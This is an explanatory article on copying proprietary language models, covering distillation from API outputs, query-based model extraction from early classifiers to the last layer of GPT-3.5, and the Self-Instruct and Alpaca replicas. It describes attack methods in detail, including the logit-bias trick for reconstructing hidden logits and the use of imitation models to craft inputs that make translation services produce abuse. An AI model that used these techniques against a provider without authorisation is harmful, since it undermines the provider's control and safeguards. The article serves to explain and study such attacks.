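# Copying proprietary language models by training on their outputs

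## What can be copied through an API

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training stores the model's abilities in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Some developers publish these weights, which lets anyone download and run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt to the company's server, which returns an answer.

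A customer can save the answers a model gives through an API and train another model on them. Researchers call this distillation, with the model that supplies the answers known as the teacher and the model trained on them as the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distilling someone else's model is contentious, and Stanford's Alpaca brought that practice to wide notice in 2023.

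### How a model is made

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a network with random weights to predict each next token in a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

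Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to follow instructions. The developer assembles example prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and continues the same next-token training on those answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model tries many answers, and the training program rewards the ones that score well. The score may come from human raters, another model, or a mechanical check such as running code the model wrote.

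Distillation through an API usually happens during supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher model's answers replacing human-written ones. So someone has usually already paid for the student's pretraining, most often the publisher of an open-weight model, and the student's owner saves on the later stages of training.

### What the customer sees

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) divides a product such as ChatGPT into a proprietary base model and proprietary fine-tuning data. The API conceals both. A customer can send any prompt but cannot see the training data, the architecture, or the probabilities behind each token.

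At every step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws one token. The customer normally receives only the drawn token, so a would-be copier loses the useful information in the probabilities. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed token log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in its July 2025 documentation. But in a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that several GPT-5 models still returned the log-probability of the chosen token when reasoning was off, and that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per position. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the output distributions of proprietary models inaccessible, which is slightly too strong but close to true for anyone who wants to copy a model at full strength,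 with its reasoning switched on.

Providers also withhold the reasoning trace, the long step-by-step working that current models write before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation from November 2026, no setting makes the API return the raw trace of a Claude model. Customers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. They pay for the full trace either way, and on several models the API may refuse a request that tries to get the reasoning into the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. In one of its sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens billed are reasoning that the customer never sees. Google likewise offers summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. OpenAI's hosted models withhold their raw reasoning, but anyone who runs gpt-oss, the company's open-weight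 model, has access to it, as OpenAI's guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

### What API-only release protects

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, nobody else can run the model, modify it or study its internals. The training data stays secret too, including fine-tuning examples that the company may have paid experts to write. The company earns money on every token, and it can refuse a request, monitor traffic, close an account or withdraw a model from everyone. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page from November 2026, lists shutdown dates for dozens of models, including 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it this way, because other people already have the file.

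Distillation does not reveal the teacher model's weights, but it threatens the owner's revenue and control. A competitor with a good enough student model can sell the same service for less, and the teacher's owner cannot monitor the student or switch it off, whether or not the teacher's safeguards were copied along with its skills.

### Distillation with full probabilities

The method predates chatbots, and its original form used the larger model's full set of output probabilities, which an API now hides. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large classifier, or an ensemble of them, into a network small enough to deploy. They trained the small network to match these probabilities, which they called soft targets.

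Soft targets teach more than bare answers because the wrong answers carry information. In their example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than to "carrot". That ratio says something about how the classifier generalises. The difficulty is that such probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues divided the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting them:

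$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose one wrong class has a millionth of the top class's probability and another has a billionth. At a temperature of $T = 20$, these ratios become about 0.50 and 0.35, and the student can learn from both.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected one number, its bias against that class. It could do so because the soft targets for other digits recorded how much each resembled a 3, which a label such as "8" alone does not show.

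### Distillation from text alone

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) developed a form of distillation that can be done through an API, although they had full access to their own teacher model and were trying to shrink translation systems. They compared it with word-level distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates every training sentence and the student trains on those translations as if they were the correct ones, so the student needs only the teacher's text.

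The text-only method, sequence-level distillation, did better on English to German. A student with 84 million parameters, against the teacher's 221 million, scored 14.7 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) when it trained on human translations alone. Word-level distillation raised this to 15.4 and sequence-level distillation to 18.9. The teacher scored 17.7 with the same quick decoding and 19.5 with beam search, a slower procedure that tracks several partial translations at once and returns the best one it finds. On Thai to English, with beam search, the two methods scored about the same. Losing the probabilities therefore doesn't always make the student worse. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student benefits from using its capacity on the teacher's best output and not on the rest of the distribution.

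The researchers knew which inputs to give the teacher model because they used its own training sentences, whereas an API customer has to guess.

### The loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a complete answer, $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives that answer, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts that the copier sends. The student minimises the average negative log-probability of the answers that come back:

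$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *SODA* (2026) calls the same formula the dominant approach for teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude, with the loss computed only on the tokens of the answer, not the prompt.

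Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x)$ inside the expectation splits the loss in two:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,H(p(\cdot \mid x)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\,\big]$$

$H$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how much its answers vary from one draw to the next. Training the student cannot change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between teacher and student. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two give every answer the same probability.

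Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the teacher gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The teacher's entropy is then $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500$ nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). An untrained student that gives each answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Training on the teacher's answers can reduce that loss by at most the difference, 0.193 nats.

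| Student | P(A) | P(B) | Loss (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Fitted to ten sampled answers, seven A and three B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.526 | 0.026 |
| Trained almost entirely on the teacher's favourite answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.429 |
| Identical to the teacher | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0 |

The student trained on the favourite answer has a wider gap than the untrained one, but it answers A almost every time, so if A is correct it is more reliable than its teacher. Similarly, the translations of Kim and Rush's student improved even though its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the human reference translations, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. Many copiers only want a useful student, and a student can be useful without a small gap.

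### Three limits on a copy

With unlimited samples and a capable enough student, the gap closes, but only on the prompts the copier sends, because the formula averages the gap over $D$. What a copy learns therefore depends on the coverage of the prompts, the number of samples and the student's ability.

Coverage is the easiest limit to see in experiments. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations and fine-tuned several small open-weight models on them. GPT-4o graded the results. Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.6 points on held-out prompts from the same set, but only 0.1 to 1.2 points on three other sets. Qwen2.5-14B gained 0.6 points on the original set and lost 0.9 on one of the others. Gudibande and colleagues saw the same pattern with ChatGPT as the teacher.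 Broad conversational data did not improve answers to factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, while data made for such questions helped a great deal. Students do generalise beyond their training prompts, and well-pretrained students generalise further, but the training loss gives no guarantee about their answers to other prompts.

The number of samples matters because each answer is a single draw. In the two-answer example, one query that returned full probabilities would give the exact value of 0.8. From text alone, the typical error in estimating it is about 0.13 after ten answers, 0.04 after a hundred and 0.004 after ten thousand. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so a copier samples only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Even for a single German sentence, the translation that Kim and Rush's teacher model produced by picking the most likely word at each step had, on average,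 only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. A student model can still learn a lot from one answer to each of many prompts, because it combines evidence across similar prompts.

Ye and colleagues use a toy case to show how a student's limited ability restricts what it can copy. The teacher is a distribution over the digits 0 to 9 with several peaks, and the student can represent only a single bell curve, so it can't match the teacher however many samples it trains on. The standard loss rises steeply wherever the teacher puts probability and the student puts almost none, so the trained student spreads itself over all the peaks and fits none of them well. They also tried a method in which a second network learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains by reinforcement learning to score well with that network. That student fit the part of the distribution it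 could represent. The same method also beat plain fine-tuning on real models with the same collected answers, so a copier can get more out of text than the standard loss allows. Zhu and colleagues go further and have the teacher write feedback, which they convert into training signal on the student's own attempts.

The student model needs to be more capable when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. If the teacher generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, a student trained only on the answers must either produce them without intermediate steps or develop its own way to work them out.

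### What "clone" can mean

In the strictest sense, a clone is a model with the same weights, which could be obtained by stealing the weights file. Distillation does not produce such a clone, because the loss does not include the teacher's weights and two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Hinton and colleagues presented this as an advantage of the method. They described a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of another size or design can also learn.

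In a looser sense, a clone is a model that gives the same answers as its teacher on every possible prompt, or the same probabilities if the teacher draws its answers at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of twenty tokens, so nobody could verify such a clone, let alone train one by querying the teacher.

People who distil a commercial model usually want comparable performance on chosen tasks, and "copy" is the better word for a student that achieves it. Gudibande and colleagues separate local imitation, which covers one task or domain, from broad imitation of everything the teacher does. Broad imitation needs an extremely diverse set of prompts and a student that generalises as the teacher does. The strength of a claim to have matched a teacher depends on the test used. With the reinforcement-learning method, Ye and colleagues brought Qwen2.5-14B to 52.1 on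 their home set of chat prompts, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. The same Qwen model had scored 50.0 before any training with GPT-5's answers, so the test barely distinguished the two models even then.

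## Model extraction by query, from small classifiers to part of GPT-3.5, 2016–2024

Security researchers were copying models through APIs years before ChatGPT. They call this model extraction. Some try to recover a model's parameters, and others only to reproduce its behaviour.

In 2016, the models on sale were small. Amazon, Google, BigML and other companies trained models on tables of data that customers uploaded, then answered queries to those models. BigML and Google also let customers charge other people for predictions. Most of these services returned a precise probability with each answer, and *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these probabilities were enough to reconstruct simple models.

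### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With two features, the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

An outsider doesn't know $w_1$, $w_2$ or $b$, but can undo the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

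Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, and three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return probabilities of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The left-hand side is then about 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first value is $b$, and subtracting it from the other two gives the remaining parameters, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. Copying a model with $d$ features takes $d + 1$ queries, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

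Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's service, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. They recovered a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. A model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents, including the queries needed to work out how Amazon pre-processed the inputs. BigML sold access to decision trees, which give no such equations because all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same confidence score. The researchers instead used the score to identify the leaf, and varied one feature at a time to find where the tree branched. A credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries. All these copies agreed with their targets on every input tested.

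Copying a model takes more queries when its probabilities are hidden. On simple two-class models, solving equations based on the probabilities took 41 queries on average, while an older method that uses only the predicted class took about 2,050. Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so a solver can converge on a wrong answer. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries that returned probabilities produced a copy that agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs.

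### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. If the original classifies a badly written 1 as a 7, an accurate copy answers 1 and a faithful copy answers 7. A competitor who wants a cheaper product needs accuracy, while someone looking for inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too.

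A copy with perfect fidelity on every possible input is functionally equivalent to the original. Even functional equivalence does not determine the exact weights, since in many networks doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving all those leading out of it changes no output.

A student trained on a teacher's answers achieves high accuracy much more easily than high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained students on one teacher's labels for small pictures of clothing. Even when they fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, leaving only tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement was just 93.7% on test pictures and 65.7% on random noise. By contrast, a student trained with 250 queries and many unlabelled photographs of house numbers reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 97.4%.

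To get closer to functional equivalence, they recovered the weights directly instead of training a copy. The target networks had one hidden layer of neurons that output zero until their input becomes positive and then pass it on unchanged. As the input to such a network moves along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. By measuring how the slope changes at a kink in each input direction, they recovered that neuron's incoming weights, up to a scale factor and a sign that they fixed with further queries. They then used linear algebra to find the last layer. A copy of a network with 100,000 parameters, made with about 1.2 million queries, disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test images. But the method needs raw logits at 64-bit precision, and it fails if the outputs are rounded or the model returns only the predicted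 class.

### Copying language models by behaviour

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, returned to training a copy on the target model's answers. Google had published BERT, a pretrained language model, for anyone to download, and companies fine-tuned it for particular tasks. Krishna and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no data for the task could copy such a fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned BERT to make their own target models, queried them, and then fine-tuned the original BERT on the answers.

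Some of the queries were random strings of words. For reading comprehension, where the model picks the answer out of a passage, the researchers made a nonsense passage and built a question from its words, such as "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" Other queries used real text from Wikipedia, although the reading comprehension questions were still scrambled. The number of queries matched the size of the teacher's training set. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

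| Task | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
| Find the answer in a passage (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |

Training on random words failed to converge on a set of yes-or-no questions, and it is unclear why it works on other tasks. People who tried to answer the nonsense questions matched the teacher's exact answer only 22% of the time, mostly by looking for words that the question shared with the passage. The student trained on random words also did not copy the teacher very faithfully, with an F1 of only 50.5 against the teacher's answers on fresh nonsense questions.

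Withholding probabilities made hardly any difference this time. When the teacher returned only its chosen label, the student trained on Wikipedia text scored 91.3% on film reviews, down from 91.4%, and 77.1% on sentence pairs, down from 77.8%. Labels can be enough to train a student that already has good weights, whereas solving for unknown weights requires precise numbers.

The copy got most of its knowledge of English from a pretrained model that the copier had downloaded for free, and it learned the task from the API's answers. Krishna and colleagues repeated the reading-comprehension experiment with QANet, a network of 1.3 million parameters that had never been pretrained as a language model. Trained on real questions with the BERT teacher's answers, QANet scored 79.5 F1, almost the same as with human answers, so it was large enough to learn the task. With scrambled questions, it scored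 58.9 on Wikipedia passages and 55.9 on random words. Those scores relied on ready-made word vectors, and without them QANet scored 54.0 and 43.2. The BERT student lost only 4.5 points when it switched from real questions to scrambled ones on Wikipedia passages. XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, scored 89.2 on the same queries, closer to the teacher than the BERT student.

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the commercial translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each, collected the German translations and trained a standard translation network on the pairs. On news text the copies scored 31.5, 32.4 and 27.6 BLEU, against 32.0, 32.9 and 27.8 for the originals. On transcripts of talks, which were unlike the training sentences, the copies stayed within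 0.9 points of the originals. For Nepali to English, where public data is scarce, the best public system scored 15.1, Google 22.1 and the copy 22.0, so the copy reproduced nearly all of the advantage Google had gained from its private investment.

The translation copies also reproduced the originals' mistakes. Systran translated "boson" in "an extraordinarily banal boson" as *Sohn*, German for "son", and so did its copy. Wallace and colleagues used the copies to design nonsense inputs meant to make the originals produce threats or abuse. The inputs worked on Google 17.5% of the time, about twice as often as those designed with a network trained on human translations.

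The estimated cost of collecting the German data was $12,803 through Google's official API and $6,000 through Bing's. Scraping a free demonstration page with rented computers would have cost about $10.

These students had no pretrained language model to start from, but they trained on millions of real sentences. This is consistent with the QANet result, because QANet also did well when it had real questions. A student has to learn the language from pretraining or from the queries, and it can't learn it from nonsense queries. Both experiments copied models built for narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about copying a general assistant.

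### The last layer of GPT-3.5

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, returned to exact recovery, this time with commercial language models. At each step, the network turns the prompt into a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

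The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the logits have only as much freedom as the hidden vector. Take a toy model with two hidden numbers and four tokens, whose logits are $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. Three prompts give these outputs:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 3, −3) |
| C | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |

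The logits for C are the average of those for A and B. Any further output will also be a combination of A and B, so an outsider can conclude that the hidden vector has two entries. For a real model, Carlini and colleagues collected more outputs than the hidden vector could have entries and used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to count the independent ones. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden vector has 2,048 entries, the count levelled off at 2,048 (their automated version gave 2,047).

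The same calculation recovers the last layer's weight matrix $W$, but only up to an invertible linear transformation. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W$ with $WG$ and the hidden state $h$ with $G^{-1}h$ leaves every logit unchanged, so the attacker gets $WG$ for some unknown $G$.

APIs did not return full logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's logit, a feature meant for encouraging or blocking particular words. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was already on top. If the API then reports log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$, the difference between the original logits is

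$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Four tokens fit into each query alongside $R$, and the attacker repeats this until the vocabulary runs out.

OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five models and confirmed the sizes it found.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost to find size | Cost to recover last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
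| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not run the attacks that these estimates describe. They extracted only the hidden size of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices matched the real ones with an error below 0.0007 after correcting for $G$. For comparison, random weights had an error of about 0.02 in the researchers' tests on open-weight models.

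Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak independently and did publish a size estimate. Their measurements of gpt-3.5-turbo indicated a hidden size of at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured size. From that guess they made another, that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width have about that many.

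Google changed its API first, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024, according to the project's web page, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. One defence that Carlini and colleagues had proposed was to stop customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until that token is chosen instead, and the bias needed reveals the gap between their logits. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing the bias feature would work but would hurt customers with legitimate uses for it.

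Access to log-probabilities has narrowed since then. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering it, and only for a handful of models. Researchers have since extracted mostly details. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, worked out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compute their logits in a 16-bit number format. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding errors to recover the logits' absolute values, whereas earlier attacks had found only the differences between them. They also recovered a small public model's entire last layer from its token choices alone, again up to a linear transformation.

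### Why the other layers stay hidden

In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model with a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the rest. Their method depends on the last step being linear, and the computation before it is nonlinear. Because $G$ is unknown, even the hidden vector is available only in scrambled form.

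Working forwards from the input doesn't help much either. Jagielski and colleagues found their kinks by changing the input very slightly, which is possible with the brightness of a pixel but not with text, because tokens are discrete. Language models also contain components that the kink method cannot handle, such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the prompt.

Cryptographers have extended the kink method much further on simpler networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports recovering all 1.2 million parameters of an image classifier with eight hidden layers. LLaMA 7B is nearly 6,000 times that size. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes a method that recovered nearly a million parameters from predicted classes alone. That method may not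 scale to much deeper networks because, as *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out, one neuron that is almost always switched on can block the attack, and catching it switched off becomes exponentially harder with depth. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) credits Brunner and colleagues with a way to recover a single attention head, the basic unit of the attention mechanism, but their extension to a one-layer transformer assumes that the rest of the layer can already be solved.

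By 2024, researchers could recover small networks exactly and one linear layer of a large one. Neither is much use to a competitor. Finlayson and colleagues note that knowing a model's hidden size does not help a rival improve its model, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was any more dangerous than distillation. Wallace and colleagues had come within 0.6 BLEU of three commercial products without recovering any of their weights.

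## Self-Instruct, Alpaca and the first open replicas, 2022–2023

A general assistant is harder to copy than a translation service, because the copier needs prompts for everything people might ask, from emails and recipes to Python code. Writing tens of thousands of prompts by hand is expensive, and people tend to come up with the same familiar tasks. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to generate both the prompts and the answers. The aim was to make GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, follow instructions with very little human labour, not to copy a product. Three months later, a group at Stanford adapted the method to train a Meta model on an OpenAI model's answers.

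### One task through the Self-Instruct loop

The loop starts with a pool of 175 seed tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates. Each task has an instruction and one worked example. For instance, the instruction "Given the name of an exercise, explain how to do it." is paired with the input "Burpees" and an output that describes the movement.

In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool: six that people wrote and two that GPT-3 generated earlier, which add variety. The program numbers them in a list headed "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". As a base model, GPT-3 simply continues the list, adding up to seven tasks. Suppose the exercise task is among the eight and GPT-3 continues with "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels." (The dataset does contain this instruction, but its link to the exercise task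 is only for illustration.)

The program then uses GPT-3 to decide whether the new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt for this step contains 31 seed tasks, each labeled with the right decision, 12 "yes" and 19 "no". The exercise task is one of the 19 labeled "no", and counting vowels isn't a classification task either.

For such tasks, GPT-3 is prompted with worked examples from other tasks, then generates an input followed by its output. Here the input is "hello", and the output gives its length as 5 and its number of vowels as 2. This order worked badly for classification. When asked for examples for a grammatical error detection task, GPT-3 usually generated correct sentences, so nearly all the examples would have had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first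 lists the possible labels and then generates an input to fit each one.

The last step is filtering. To keep the pool varied, the program compares each new instruction with every existing one using ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in order but not necessarily side by side, has $\ell$ words, then in its usual form

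$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The program rejects an instruction if its similarity score against any other is 0.7 or more. The vowel task has 12 words and the exercise task has 11, and they share only "given" and "of", so they score 4/23, or 0.17. "Given the name of a dance, explain how to do it" shares nine of its 11 words with the exercise task, so it would score 0.82 and be rejected. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, along with duplicate examples and outputs that just repeat the input.

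The vowel task joins the pool, and a later round may draw it as one of the two generated instructions. When the pool is large enough, the researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on it, with the instruction and input as the prompt and the output as the answer to learn. They vary the prompt layout so that the model does not depend on one format.

### GPT-3 as its own teacher

Wang and colleagues produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600 in API fees. One of them checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and everything was right in 54%. In one example they list as invalid, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python. Even the percentages may be too high, because the examples they list as valid include directions for tying shoelaces that involve wrapping the lace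 around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data cost another $338 and changed the model a great deal. The main test used 119 tasks, with 100 examples each, from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks with written instructions. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers.

| Model | Score |
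|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001), OpenAI's own fine-tuned GPT-3 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the benchmark's training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on both its own data and the benchmark's training tasks | 51.6 |

Self-Instruct also tested the models on 252 new instructions closer to what ordinary users want, such as help with an email. Its authors wrote the instructions and rated the answers themselves. The fine-tuned GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer five percentage points less often than the oldest version of OpenAI's InstructGPT tested. The two newer versions did better.

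GPT-3 was both teacher and student, which Wang and colleagues describe as distilling a model's knowledge "to itself". Apart from the seed tasks, GPT-3 had generated all the training data, so it can't have gained much new knowledge when its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The untuned model scored badly because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should have. Fine-tuning mostly taught it to use what it had learned in pretraining. That would explain why data with so many errors worked, and why scores levelled off after a few hundred instructions on the benchmark and about 16,000 on the user-oriented instructions. It also complicates any claim about copying, since a base model can improve this much without a stronger teacher.

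A stronger teacher did help, though. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs but replaced GPT-3's outputs with those of text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's best general-purpose model. GPT-3 fine-tuned on these outputs did 10% better in the human ratings than GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own outputs.

### Alpaca

On 13 March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues announced Alpaca, which they made by training LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on outputs from text-davinci-003. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers on 24 February, and someone leaked the weights to the public within about a week.

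The Stanford group began with the same 175 seed tasks but simplified the loop. Stanford's code repository lists five changes:

- text-davinci-003 replaced the base model as the generator.
- A new prompt spelled out what the instructions should be like, since this teacher could follow directions.
- Each request produced 20 instructions.
- The separate treatment of classification tasks disappeared.
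- Each instruction had only one example.

Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost less than $500 to generate. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and cost less than $100. Each example cost less than one cent, or less than 1.2 cents including training. In December 2022, OpenAI charged two cents per thousand tokens for the original GPT-3, so one cent bought 500 tokens.

Fine-tuning Alpaca for three hours on eight chips took 24 GPU-hours. Pretraining LLaMA 7B took about 82,000, according to a table in the announcement of Vicuna, another model fine-tuned from LLaMA that month. At the price the Stanford group paid, the pretraining would have cost up to $340,000. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid for it. OpenAI had also paid for the reinforcement learning that shaped text-davinci-003's answers, and Alpaca's training used only supervised fine-tuning on those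 answers.

### What 90 wins to 89 can show

The five students who developed Alpaca compared it with its teacher model, text-davinci-003, by judging blind pairs of answers to Wang and colleagues' user-oriented instructions. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised them, and they warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

Alpaca won 50.3% of 179 decisions, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points. Its true win rate could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 58%, even if the decisions were independent and the judges were typical of users. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 385 comparisons. The result does rule out the possibility that these judges would prefer the teacher's answers two times out of three.

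The choice of questions matters more than the sample size. The instructions cover topics such as email, social media and productivity tools, where many answers are good enough. Vicuna's developers later pointed out that the best chatbots all answered them well, so people struggled to see a difference. A judge who reads two fluent answers may also miss a factual error. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city lost that status in 1974.

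Alpaca acquired the style of its teacher, text-davinci-003. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short. Taori and colleagues published the data, the code and an online demo, which they later closed because of hosting costs and weak content filters. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

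### Other sources of imitation data

The developers of the next students changed where the prompts came from, which teacher answered them, or both.

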